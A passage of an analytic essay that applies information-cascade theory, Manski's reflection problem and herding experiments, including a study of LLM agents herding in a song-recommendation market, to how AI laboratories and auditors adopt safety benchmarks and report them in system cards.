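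There is little evidence that developers select safety tests this way. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. They also describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, but didn't disclose this until it announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score. Both cases show that developers care a lot about looking good on well-known tests. But neither involves a safety test, and Meta was choosing which model to use for each test rather than which tests to use.

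The last explanation is that the test is good and evaluators have each worked this out for themselves. This is surely common, but it rarely produces near-unanimity unless the evidence is very clear. For 95% of evaluators to choose the better test without looking at one another's choices, their own checks would have to be right 95% of the time.

Evaluators can also agree without copying one another because they have read the same thing. If 20 laboratories adopt a benchmark after reading a persuasive paper that praises it, they may never have looked at one another's choices. Their adoptions would still provide little more evidence about the benchmark than the paper alone. Such agreement can be as misleading as a cascade, even though it arises differently.

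### What each explanation predicts

These explanations are easiest to tell apart when something changes. For each one, the table lists what we would expect evaluators to do if it were the only cause and a better test existed or became available.

| Why evaluators use the test | Somebody publishes a serious flaw | A leading laboratory stops using it | A better test appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Evaluators go back to their own evidence, and many leave | Others reconsider if they think the laboratory has learned something | Use spreads once early adopters or published checks favour it |
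| Coordination benefit | Most stay, unless the flaw outweighs the value of matching | Others may follow, whatever its reason for leaving | Evaluators may all prefer it and still wait for one another |
| Reputational herding | Evaluators stay until using the test looks incompetent | Leaving becomes safer for everyone else | Evaluators wait for somebody respected to go first |
| A rule or buyer names the test | Evaluators stay until the rule changes | Nothing changes for those whom the rule still binds | Evaluators may add it, but they keep the old test |
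| The test flatters models | Developers stay while readers accept the scores | Other developers stay if their own scores look good | Developers adopt it if they score well on it |
| Independent judgement | Evaluators leave if the flaw makes the test worse than an alternative | Evaluators look at its reasons and decide for themselves | Each moves when its own checks favour the new test |

Cascades and coordination benefits differ most clearly in how evaluators may respond to a published flaw in the test. A cascade rests on very little evidence, so one good check can lead evaluators to rely on their own opinions again. But because a coordination benefit doesn't depend on evidence about the test's quality, evaluators who read the check, believe it and have a better test available may still have good reason to keep using the flawed one.

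The prediction is less decisive in practice. Evaluators might keep using a test because they never saw the check, or because they think the flaw is minor. Branford and Kraft observe that people use benchmarks as much as ever even though the limitations are widely known, and infer that measurement quality alone cannot explain the benchmarks' authority. That counts against a pure cascade. But they also say that the field lacks a better alternative. If so, people who keep using the benchmarks may just be choosing the best tests available.

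A cascade also can't be inferred just because evaluators abandon a test after someone publishes a flaw in it, since evaluators who had chosen the test independently would do the same. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing whether the evaluators relied on each other when they adopted the test.

A laboratory's departure best helps distinguish a cascade from a desire for comparable scores when the laboratory left for a reason unrelated to the test's quality, such as a new licence fee that only it has to pay. In a cascade, other evaluators who knew the reason would learn nothing about the test from the departure, so they would stay. If they used the test because they wanted comparable scores, they would lose some of that benefit whatever the reason for the departure, and some might leave.

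### Why matching choices cannot reveal their cause

Counting who uses which test, however carefully, won't show whether evaluators influence one another's choices. Manski (1993) called this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A researcher sees that people in a group behave alike and wants to know whether the group's average behaviour influences its members. But that average is made up of the members' own behaviour, so the two will match whether or not the members influence one another.

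In a simple version of his model, an evaluator's probability of using a test depends on its own needs, *z*, and on the share of its group that uses the test, *ȳ*:

$$y=\beta\bar y+\gamma z$$

Here *β* measures the influence of the group, and *γ* the effect of the evaluator's needs. If everyone in the group has the same needs, averaging both sides gives

$$\bar y=\frac{\gamma z}{1-\beta}$$

Suppose 80% of the evaluators who examine consumer chatbots use the barking-dog benchmark, and none of those who examine coding tools do. The variable *z* is 1 for the chatbot group and 0 for the other. One possible explanation is that evaluators don't influence each other, and examining chatbots raises the chance of using the benchmark by 80 percentage points (*β* = 0, *γ* = 0.8). Another is that examining chatbots raises the chance by only 40 points, and each evaluator's probability also rises by half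 of its group's rate of use (*β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.4). Half of 80% is another 40 points, so the total is again 80%. Both explanations fit the figures equally well, and data on more evaluators of the same two kinds would not help to choose between them.

Manski found that a researcher can sometimes separate the two effects, but only if they already know each person's reference group, the people whose behaviour might influence that person. Nobody has this information for AI evaluators. A small auditor might watch the large laboratories, other auditors or the public institutes, and a researcher who guessed wrong could find influence where there was none.

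Even if a researcher established that *β* was above zero, we would know that evaluators influence one another but not why. They might learn from others, want comparable scores or fear being wrong alone, and any of these would make *β* positive. In a 1991 draft of the paper, Manski lists "conformity", "bandwagons" and "herd behavior" among the names people give to this one effect.

The draft lists three sources of evidence on social influence: randomized experiments, people's stated reasons for their actions, and records of their behavior. An experiment on AI tests could show every evaluator the tests themselves, and also show a randomly chosen group which tests others had adopted. If no participant's score would be published or compared, any remaining influence would probably come from learning.

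Statements about why people choose a test are easier to collect. Narayanan told The Markup that people stay with a popular benchmark because they want to compare new models with old ones, which is evidence for a coordination benefit. But a developer that picked a test for its flattering scores is unlikely to say so, and an auditor that copied its competitors may sincerely believe it was following best practice.

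Notes that evaluators wrote before they learned what others had chosen would be better evidence, especially if the evaluators later wrote that they had changed their minds because of what others had adopted. Tests that laboratories run in private would also be informative, because a laboratory cannot use a score that no outsider sees to impress customers or protect its reputation. It may still want to compare that score with its rivals' published results, however.

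Several causes may also act together. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that most real cases combine learning with rewards, punishments and the benefits of doing what others do. For instance, evaluators might first adopt a test through a cascade and then keep it because of the benefits of coordination. In the example with 21 evaluators, someone who knows that the barking-dog benchmark is the worse test will stay with it only if at least 19 of the other 20 use it. A check published before adoption had gone that far could stop the poor test from spreading, but if the same check were published a few years later, evaluators might all accept that the test is poor and still use it.

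## Experiments on following others against one's own evidence

In a laboratory, unlike in AI evaluation, researchers know what evidence each person had before seeing other people's choices, because they provide it. Economists have run cascade experiments this way since the 1990s, mostly with students. Participants often follow others against their own evidence, but they keep relying on that evidence longer than the binary model predicts, and some badly misjudge how informative other people's choices are.

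### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the binary model into a guessing game. They randomly chose one of two urns containing different mixtures of coloured balls. Participants took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately and announcing to everyone which urn they thought it came from. Each participant earned money for a correct guess. A ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, so each ball doubled the odds in favour of the urn it pointed to.

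Participants whose own ball contradicted two matching announcements usually followed the announcements, as the model predicts. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the model predicted one.

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, re-examined 45 of these rounds, each with six participants. A cascade formed and held to the end in 64% of the rounds, and formed but broke in 27%. Participants whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, although in the model they never do. When their ball agreed with the cascade, they went against it less than 5% of the time.

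### Cascades that break and form again

Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with lines of 20 or 40 students from Caltech and UCLA. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. A ball indicated the correct guess 56% of the time in some sessions and 67% in others.

A cascade formed in all 322 lines and broke in 297 of them. Lines of 40 people with the weaker balls had 7.5 cascades on average, each lasting about two guesses, whereas the binary model predicts a single cascade lasting about 37 guesses.

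The breaks carried information, because 84% of the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, but when a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Usually, though, the same cascade formed again.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer of them when a mistake would cost more. Applied to the barking-dog benchmark, an evaluator who thinks the benchmark is the better test with probability *π* adopts it with probability

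$$P(\text{adopt})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2\pi)}}$$

where *λ* measures how closely choices follow beliefs. At zero, evaluators choose at random, and at very high values they almost always make the best choice.

When *p* is 0.7, two favourable signals put the odds at 49 to 9 in the benchmark's favour. With *λ* set at 5 for illustration, an evaluator who then gets an unfavourable signal gives the benchmark a 70% chance of being better and rejects it 12% of the time. An evaluator with a favourable signal rejects it only 1.4% of the time. A rejection is therefore a fairly good sign of an unfavourable signal, and it shifts the odds against the benchmark by a factor of almost two. Each further adoption shifts the odds in the benchmark's favour by less than 5%. Because every choice reveals a little about the evaluator's signal, learning slows but never stops, and a long enough line of evaluators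 eventually reaches the correct conclusion.

Most cascades seem to break only when private signals are weak. In one extra session, with lines of 20 people and private signals that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 cascades never broke. Under the binary model, only about one cascade in ten would be wrong at that accuracy. Judging by this session, though, a wrong one would probably last. The 70% accuracy in the benchmark example falls between the conditions where most cascades broke and the one where hardly any did, so these experiments don't show whether cascades among such evaluators would usually break.

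### How much evidence people need before they give up their own

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments to find out when people abandon their own signal. Participants might have good reason to distrust predecessors who make mistakes, so Weizsäcker didn't assume that everyone had reasoned perfectly. He used the data to estimate how often a person in each situation would have gained by going against their signal. Somebody who wanted only to be right would go against it as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants failed to do it, and they earned little more than they would have by choosing at random.

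Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found the same bias but thought Weizsäcker had exaggerated it. He had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that occurred, although the experimenters had told participants the true figure. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel used the true figure and a largely overlapping collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that participants gave up their signal once it had about a 61% chance of being wrong (odds of about 1.6 to 1), instead of 68%. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought them.

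Both thresholds are high enough to affect which test an evaluator chooses. Suppose two evaluators have adopted the barking-dog benchmark and the third has an unfavourable signal. When *p* is 0.7, the odds that the signal is wrong are 2.3 to 1, and an evaluator who behaves like the average participant would adopt the benchmark too, under either estimate. When *p* is 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the same evaluator would reject it.

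An evaluator that sticks to its own evidence in this way is more likely to be wrong, but it helps later evaluators because its choice reveals its signal. At *p* = 0.6, the third evaluator is right 40% of the time if it rejects and 60% if it adopts. If all evaluators behave this way and know that the others do, a cascade starts only when one side is three choices ahead instead of two. About eight evaluators then act on their own evidence before a cascade starts, compared with just under four in the binary model, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 31% to 23%.

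### Counting the same evidence twice

Other people's choices can also mislead someone who forgets that those people were copying too. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models people who treat each earlier choice as independent evidence, a mistake known as naive inference. A naive evaluator who sees 20 adoptions in a cascade would put the odds in the benchmark's favour at more than 20 million to 1, when the true odds are 5.4 to 1.

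This overconfidence removes the fragility that is supposed to distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. A rational evaluator with an unfavourable signal can return to its own evidence after one unfavourable published check. A naive evaluator with the same signal needs 19 such checks after 20 adoptions, and 29 after 30. Each adoption makes the herd harder to stop, much as a coordination benefit would. Evaluators who keep using a test after someone has published serious flaws in it may therefore still be in a naive cascade.

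Naive inference can also lead a group astray when people reveal much more than a yes or a no. Imagine that each evaluator announces exactly how confident it is in the benchmark, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence simply add up. A rational evaluator adds its own evidence, *s*, to the latest announcement, which already contains everybody else's. No evidence is lost and the group gradually learns the truth. A naive evaluator adds up all the announcements it has heard, so that the first four announce

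$$s_1,\qquad s_1+s_2,\qquad 2s_1+s_2+s_3,\qquad 4s_1+2s_2+s_3+s_4$$

By the tenth announcement, the first evaluator's evidence has been counted 256 times, which gives it as much weight as the other nine evaluators' evidence combined. If that evidence is misleading, the group can become almost certain of the wrong answer, even where rational people would have found the right one.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested how common this mistake is with 168 students at University College London. Each participant received a number (the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips) and saw earlier participants' entries. The task, which required no probability theory, was to enter the sum of their own number and all the earlier participants' numbers.

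In one version, participants took turns one at a time, and the correct answer was the previous entry plus one's own number. Three-quarters gave this answer. Most of the rest erred towards counting earlier numbers more than once, which distorted the entries that later participants built on. Participants still earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

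Participants did much worse when four people moved at once. Each of the four second-round entries contains all four first-round numbers, so someone in the third round who adds up those entries counts the first-round numbers four times. To correct this, they must subtract three times the first-round entries. Participants did subtract something in about 35% of third-round moves, which surprised the researchers, but the remaining double counting made later entries far too extreme. Participants would have earned more by using only their own numbers.

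AI developers sometimes publish system cards at about the same time, after reading the same earlier ones, so the version with four people is probably the better guide to how errors would spread among them. It may understate that spread, because Eyster and colleagues suggest that adding numbers might make the overlap easier to notice than it is in real life. But they also say that people may handle the overlap better when they are watching real behaviour.

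The same people can be too attached to their own evidence in one situation and too trusting of a crowd in another. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012), in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, found both biases in one experiment, where some participants guessed after watching a separate line of people whose choices they couldn't affect. Trusting the crowd too much, or naive herding, cost participants much more than stubbornness did. It is also worse for the group, because a stubborn evaluator gives later evaluators new evidence, while a naive one passes on old evidence that they may count again.

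### A market for unknown songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) showed how much early choices can influence a group. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices, while the rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in these worlds than among people choosing alone, and a song that did well in one world could do badly in another. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

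*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the design with language models in place of people. Its 13 experiments, one for each model, used 168,480 agents in total. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In each experiment, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendation counts. The others were split into 16 worlds of 720 agents each, where they saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Half of these worlds also listed the songs in order of popularity.

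All 13 models herded. The researchers measured how much by comparing each song's share of recommendations with its share when agents chose alone. By their measure, the shift was about nine times as large for the models as for people in the 2006 experiment when only counts were shown, and about four times as large when the list was also sorted by popularity.

Models that reason before answering were less susceptible, although GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, herded heavily. Models with higher scores on a general index of ability were also less susceptible. When the list was in order of popularity, GPT-5 moved little further than people had, while Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model on the index, moved more than eight times as far. Three reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also slightly more predictable than people from one world to the next.

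The table gives two correlations for the worlds with ordered lists. One is between the songs' final popularity and their popularity among agents who chose alone. The other is between the choices of the first 30 agents and those of all later agents.

| Population | Popularity and independent appeal | First 30 and all later choices |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 experiment | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 |
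| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents largely determined the outcome for the other 690, and the songs themselves had little effect on it.

The models differed most from people in whether later choices corrected earlier ones. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when the list was ordered by popularity. Models that herded less didn't necessarily correct themselves more. Hashemi and colleagues note that the models might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

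The comparison with people is rough because the 2006 participants heard and downloaded music, while the agents read lyrics and recommended songs. People also tended to pick songs near the top of a list, which most of the models did not, so some of the apparent human herding in the ordered lists may have been convenience. Each world contained copies of a single model, and a mixture of models might behave differently. Hashemi and colleagues expect more capable models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, though perhaps not on harder ones or under social pressure. Hiding popularity figures from AI agents that choose or check benchmarks would still be sensible.

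### From students to expert organisations

Choosing a safety test is more like guessing an urn than choosing a song, because one test can be objectively better than another. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (Dvorak and Fischbacher, 2024) found that people relied on what they learned from others when a task had an objectively correct answer, and on their own preferences when it was a matter of taste. The urn experiments also leave out comparable scores and professional reputations, so participants who abandon their own evidence are probably trying to learn from others. Learning alone is therefore enough to produce the behaviour.

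These experiments don't show how often laboratories and auditors would follow others against their own evidence. Participants in an urn experiment know exactly how reliable each ball is as evidence. An evaluator who has read 40 of the 400 barking-dog requests doesn't know how often such a check misleads, and knows even less about how carefully other evaluators looked. It may hold out too long if it underestimates their work, or give in too early if it overestimates how much they did. Unlike the participants, who couldn't gather more evidence, it can also read another 40 requests before deciding.

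The closest thing to evidence about experts comes from finance. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) compared professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with students in an urn game, over more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals were better at judging how informative other people's guesses were. Unlike the students' choices, theirs did not depend on whether they stood to gain or lose money.

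That kind of expertise may not carry over to AI evaluation. Traders see prices move every day, so they soon find out when they have read too much into what others are doing. An auditor who copies a poor test may not learn that it is poor for years, or at all if nobody checks.

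## First premise: evaluators see earlier choices but not the reasons

Evaluators can usually find out which public tests a laboratory ran on a model, but they less often learn what the laboratory thinks of those tests. The binary model similarly assumes that evaluators choose one after another, that each sees every earlier choice, and that nobody sees the evidence behind those choices. All three assumptions are only partly true of AI evaluation. The assumption about hidden evidence is further complicated because laboratories seem to base many of their own decisions on private tests, so their use of a public test may be weak evidence that they trust it.

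### Who chooses first

On 1 September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model with two levels of safeguards. Three days later, Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, discussed OpenAI's new model and OpenAI's benchmark comparison with Fable 5.1. OpenAI had time to add Fable 5.1's scores to a table, but hardly enough to choose and run new safety tests in response.

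Yet both companies reported results on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also reported results on ExploitGym, another cyber test in Anthropic's card. ExploitBench dates from May 2026, and Anthropic had written about it before the September card. OpenAI may have noticed Anthropic using it, or both companies may have read the paper that introduced it.

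If two evaluators choose at the same moment, the result of the binary model doesn't change, because the second follows its own signal anyway. Larger groups do affect it. Suppose evaluators arrive in groups of four and can't see the choices of others in their group. The first four then all act on their own signals, and a cascade starts only if at least three of them agree. With *p* at 0.7, the chance of settling on the worse test falls from 15.5% to 11.4%.

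Laboratories that release together can still read each other's cards before their next release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the previous card. Laboratories also choose repeatedly and tend to reuse tests, whereas each evaluator in the model chooses once. Anthropic, for example, had already described its three automated tests for known biological weapons in earlier cards. Treating every card as new support for a test therefore counts one laboratory's opinion several times.

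Publication dates can also mislead readers about who chose first. METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September. An auditor choosing tests in October could not have known which tests METR had used on that model.

### What system cards disclose

Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long, and for some tests it contains nearly everything another evaluator could want. For known biological weapons, Anthropic names each test and its creators, gives the scores, and states in advance what score would be notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the threshold of 0.80. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images on which experts averaged 0.221.

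Anthropic also explains why it intends to drop a test built by SecureBio. The test evaluates whether models can design DNA fragments that evade DNA manufacturers' screening and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic doubts that the results reliably show whether the designs would work biologically, because the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would fail. In the binary model, this is a published unfavourable signal. But Anthropic had raised the same concern in earlier cards while continuing to run the test, so someone who read only the list of tests would have taken those cards as favourable signals.

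Tests that a laboratory considered but didn't adopt are harder to find. The card's table of contents has no entry for them. It lists well under a hundred tests, although Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks. So readers can't tell whether Anthropic rejected a missing benchmark, ran it without reporting the score, or never looked at it.

Missing rejections can reverse what the evidence seems to show. Suppose 15 laboratories check the barking-dog benchmark independently, and five adopt it while ten reject it. With *p* at 0.7, the odds based on the full record are 69 to 1 against the benchmark. A reader who sees only the five adoptions, and assumes the other ten laboratories never checked it, will put the odds at 69 to 1 in its favour.

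Even an adoption can be hard to interpret, because a test may change but keep its name. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic reports both sets of scores and considers the differences unimportant for judging risk. OpenAI (2026) likewise updated some of its alignment evaluations. It disclosed this in a note added to its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, about three weeks after release, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

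Evaluators can see only the outline of some tests. OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. Another evaluator could copy the method, but would need requests from its own users.

Outsiders find it even harder to see how a laboratory gets from its results to a verdict. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 would not dramatically speed up AI research, mainly because staff who had used the model every day didn't think it was close to replacing senior researchers. On CoBench, a private test in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5. Anthropic suspects that a quirk of the test explains the lower score, because its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't check,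 because they have neither the problems nor the experience of using the model inside Anthropic. Anthropic also redacts many of its early indicators of faster research from its public risk report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's November card. Experts had rated the feasibility of every plan produced with the model at 3 out of 10 or lower, and he wanted to know what score would have triggered the next biology threshold. He calls such judgements "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well and agrees with this one.

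### Private tests and public benchmarks

People who build safety benchmarks often don't know whether anyone uses them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers, four in industry and one in academia. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it. Choices of test that appear in a large laboratory's system card are easy to see, but many others apparently are not.

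The industry developers didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could adapt as the product changed. One suspected that companies often publicise safety benchmarks for PR. Another worried that the benchmarks give model developers a false sense of safety.

Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed AI companies would soon train on any prompt he published, so he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One had meant to, but lost the incentive when he didn't hear whether people were using it. If nobody maintains a test, wide use can't improve it in the way Arthur's model would suggest.

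Five interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Even if only half of all industry developers relied on internal tests, all four developers in a random sample of four would do so one time in 16. The sample also wasn't random, because Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their professional network and social media. They also had to rely on people's own descriptions of their work.

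Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, found a similar pattern among people who use benchmarks. In September 2024, they interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States from research, policy and product development. All used benchmarks to compare models, but those in policy and product work usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. Many were building their own tests. One participant who worked on safety couldn't use public benchmarks because his company had its own definition of safety. Another kept the company's test data private so that AI developers couldn't train on it.

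Public benchmarks still had some influence. A bad score could lead a team to look for a bug or even abandon a model, but a good score was rarely enough reason to release one. One software developer had never seen anybody decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark.

The same developer said that anyone who read through the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, would find many of them irrelevant or wrong. A doctoral student said that researchers use MMLU and two other well-known benchmarks "because everyone uses them", which Hardy and colleagues take to mean that the benchmarks have no inherent value. This probably isn't a cascade, because someone who runs a test they think is poor is more likely to want comparable scores or to fear looking odd without them.

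Hardy and colleagues also labelled passages in the transcripts by what people wanted from a benchmark. They used the label for standardised comparison 18 times, the label for a customer's request four times, and the label for mere popularity not at all. These counts support coordination benefits as an explanation, although few people would admit to running a test just because it is popular. The interviews are also two years old, and most weren't about safety testing.

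### How much an adoption is worth

A cascade is possible when laboratories keep their doubts private. If a laboratory publishes its barking-dog score but doesn't disclose the mislabelled requests its staff found, the next evaluator will see only that the laboratory adopted the test, and may take that as a favourable signal. But a sensible evaluator who knows that laboratories report some tests they don't trust will give each adoption less weight.

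Suppose half of all laboratories report the barking-dog benchmark whatever they think of it, because customers expect a score. The other half report it only if they think it is the better test. With *p* at 0.7, the first laboratory will adopt the benchmark 85% of the time if it is the better test and 65% of the time if it is the worse one. Its adoption multiplies the odds in the benchmark's favour by

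$$\frac{0.5+0.5\times0.7}{0.5+0.5\times0.3}=\frac{0.85}{0.65}\approx1.31$$

instead of the usual 2.33. An evaluator with an unfavourable signal should now hold out after two adoptions, and even after three. Only after a fourth do the odds from other people's choices, about 2.9 to 1, outweigh its own signal. A rejection keeps its full weight, because only a laboratory with an unfavourable signal would reject the benchmark at this stage. One rejection therefore outweighs three adoptions, which makes it a pity that system cards contain so few of them.

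An evaluator that takes earlier adoptions at face value will copy them after seeing only two. If its own checks were unfavourable, the chance that the benchmark is the better test is then 42%, so it would do better to trust those checks.

Giving adoptions less weight delays a cascade but doesn't make it more reliable. If the first four laboratories all adopt, the cascade that follows is wrong about a quarter of the time. When half the laboratories would report the benchmark regardless, there is an 18% chance that the first four will all adopt it even if it is the worse test. In the original model, laboratories settle on a worse benchmark only 15.5% of the time, even counting cascades that start later.

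Nobody knows what share of laboratories report tests they don't trust, and the figure of one half in this example is invented. If the share is high, a poor public benchmark may do little damage inside a large laboratory that has better private tests. The people most at risk are those who see only the published scores, such as a small auditor without user logs or a government office choosing a model to buy. They can't copy the private tests or check them for faults.

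### Doubts that people publish

Published critiques are the clearest exception to the assumption that evidence stays hidden. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and published their assessments. They found that 81% test only for already identified risks, 79% rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate, and only 34% specify which risks they cover. Just 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for where the lines are drawn.

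Publishing the evidence also lets readers check the critics. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they report about 11.5 unrefused requests per thousand queries for violence and extremism, and 1.2 for sexual content. But the refusal rates and frequencies in the same table give about 1.5 for violence and extremism and 9.0 for sexual content, which reverses the order. Readers could not have found this discrepancy from the final figures alone.

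However, a broad critique may do little to help an evaluator choose between two particular tests. If an evaluator picks two of the 210 benchmarks at random, there is a 62% chance that both rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, in which case this criticism is no reason to prefer either one. Somebody would need to publish a check comparing the barking-dog benchmark with the older test to change an evaluator's choice between them.

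## Second premise: an evaluator's own evidence cannot overturn earlier choices

A cascade lasts only while no evaluator has evidence strong enough to outweigh the earlier choices. The binary model guarantees this by assuming that every signal is free and has the same modest reliability, that evaluators can only adopt or reject, and that nobody learns how a choice turned out. Real evaluators can sometimes get much stronger evidence than the model allows, especially now that AI can check a benchmark's items cheaply. But they may have little reason to look for it, and their checks may all miss the same flaw.

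### How strong a contrary check must be

If each evaluator's check is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7), two adoptions put the odds at 49 to 9 in favour of the barking-dog benchmark. The next evaluator should reject it only if its own unfavourable check is right more than 84.5% of the time. This threshold is 69% when *p* is 0.6 and 94% when *p* is 0.8, because earlier choices are more reliable when everyone's checks are more accurate.

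How easily an evaluator can clear that bar depends on what is wrong with the test. Suppose that 5% of the benchmark's requests are faulty if it is the better test and 25% if it is the worse one, and that the two earlier adopters only skimmed it. An evaluator who spends an afternoon reading 40 requests and finds seven or more faulty ones has enough evidence to reject the benchmark, which could end the cascade. This will happen about 90% of the time if the benchmark is the worse test and less than 1% of the time if it is the better one.

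Low validity is much harder to detect. An evaluator could read all 400 requests, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether a model that declines them would also refuse to help a subtler cruel user. To find out, the evaluator would have to compare models' scores with how the models behave elsewhere, and few evaluators have the records to do that.

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that a group can settle permanently on the wrong choice if there is a limit to how strong private signals can be. Without such a limit, somebody eventually gets a signal strong enough to overturn any run of mistakes, and the group ends up making the right choice.

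"Eventually" may be a long time. For example, suppose an evaluator's evidence can be arbitrarily strong, and sums up to a number *s* between 0 and 1 that puts the odds in the benchmark's favour at *s* to 1 − *s*. Values near 1 are common if the benchmark is the better test (the density is 2*s*), and values near 0 are common if it is the worse one (2 − 2*s*). If earlier choices put the odds at *K* to 1 in favour of a benchmark that is in fact worse, the next evaluator rejects it with probability

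$$1-\left(\frac{K}{K+1}\right)^2$$

When the odds favor the earlier choices by 49 to 9, an evaluator has a 29% chance of having strong enough evidence to dissent. At 99 to 1 the chance is only 2%, so it would take about 50 evaluators, on average, to reach one who could dissent. A field with a few dozen evaluators could easily stay wrong throughout.

In a 1996 draft, Smith and Sørensen found that when a correct herd is certain to form eventually, the average wait for it to start is infinite unless some signals reveal the truth outright. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, later work showed that the wait depends on how often very strong signals occur. They also point out that data can't show whether extremely strong signals are very rare or don't exist. For AI evaluators, how often someone does a thorough check therefore matters more than whether a decisive check is possible.

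Strong evidence can make a group of evaluators less accurate if it comes too early. If the first evaluator's checks are right 75% of the time and everybody else's are right 70% of the time, the second evaluator should copy the first even when its own check disagrees. Everyone after it should do the same, so they are all wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% if the first evaluator's checks were also right 70% of the time. A large laboratory that published first could have this effect on smaller evaluators.

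The same laboratory would be more useful later, as a dissenter, because evaluators who see it reject a test that everyone else has adopted can infer that it probably had strong evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people sometimes do better by following the minority for this reason.

When there are more than two tests to choose from, strong evidence can overturn a poor choice without identifying the best one. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) shows that a group can learn as long as someone's evidence could displace any wrong choice. For example, a check that finds a quarter of a benchmark's items faulty could displace that benchmark without showing which test should replace it.

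A group can also stop learning because its evaluators need different things. Smith and Sørensen found that people with different preferences may reach a point where nobody can learn anything from the record of choices, although everyone still uses their own evidence. Suppose some evaluators need a short test and others need a thorough one. A newcomer who sees half of them adopt the barking-dog benchmark may be unable to tell whether they thought it was good or merely short.

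### When checking costs anything

An evaluator will spend resources on a check only if the result could change its choice. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information* (Ali, 2016) builds a general theory on this principle, which can make cascades considerably worse.

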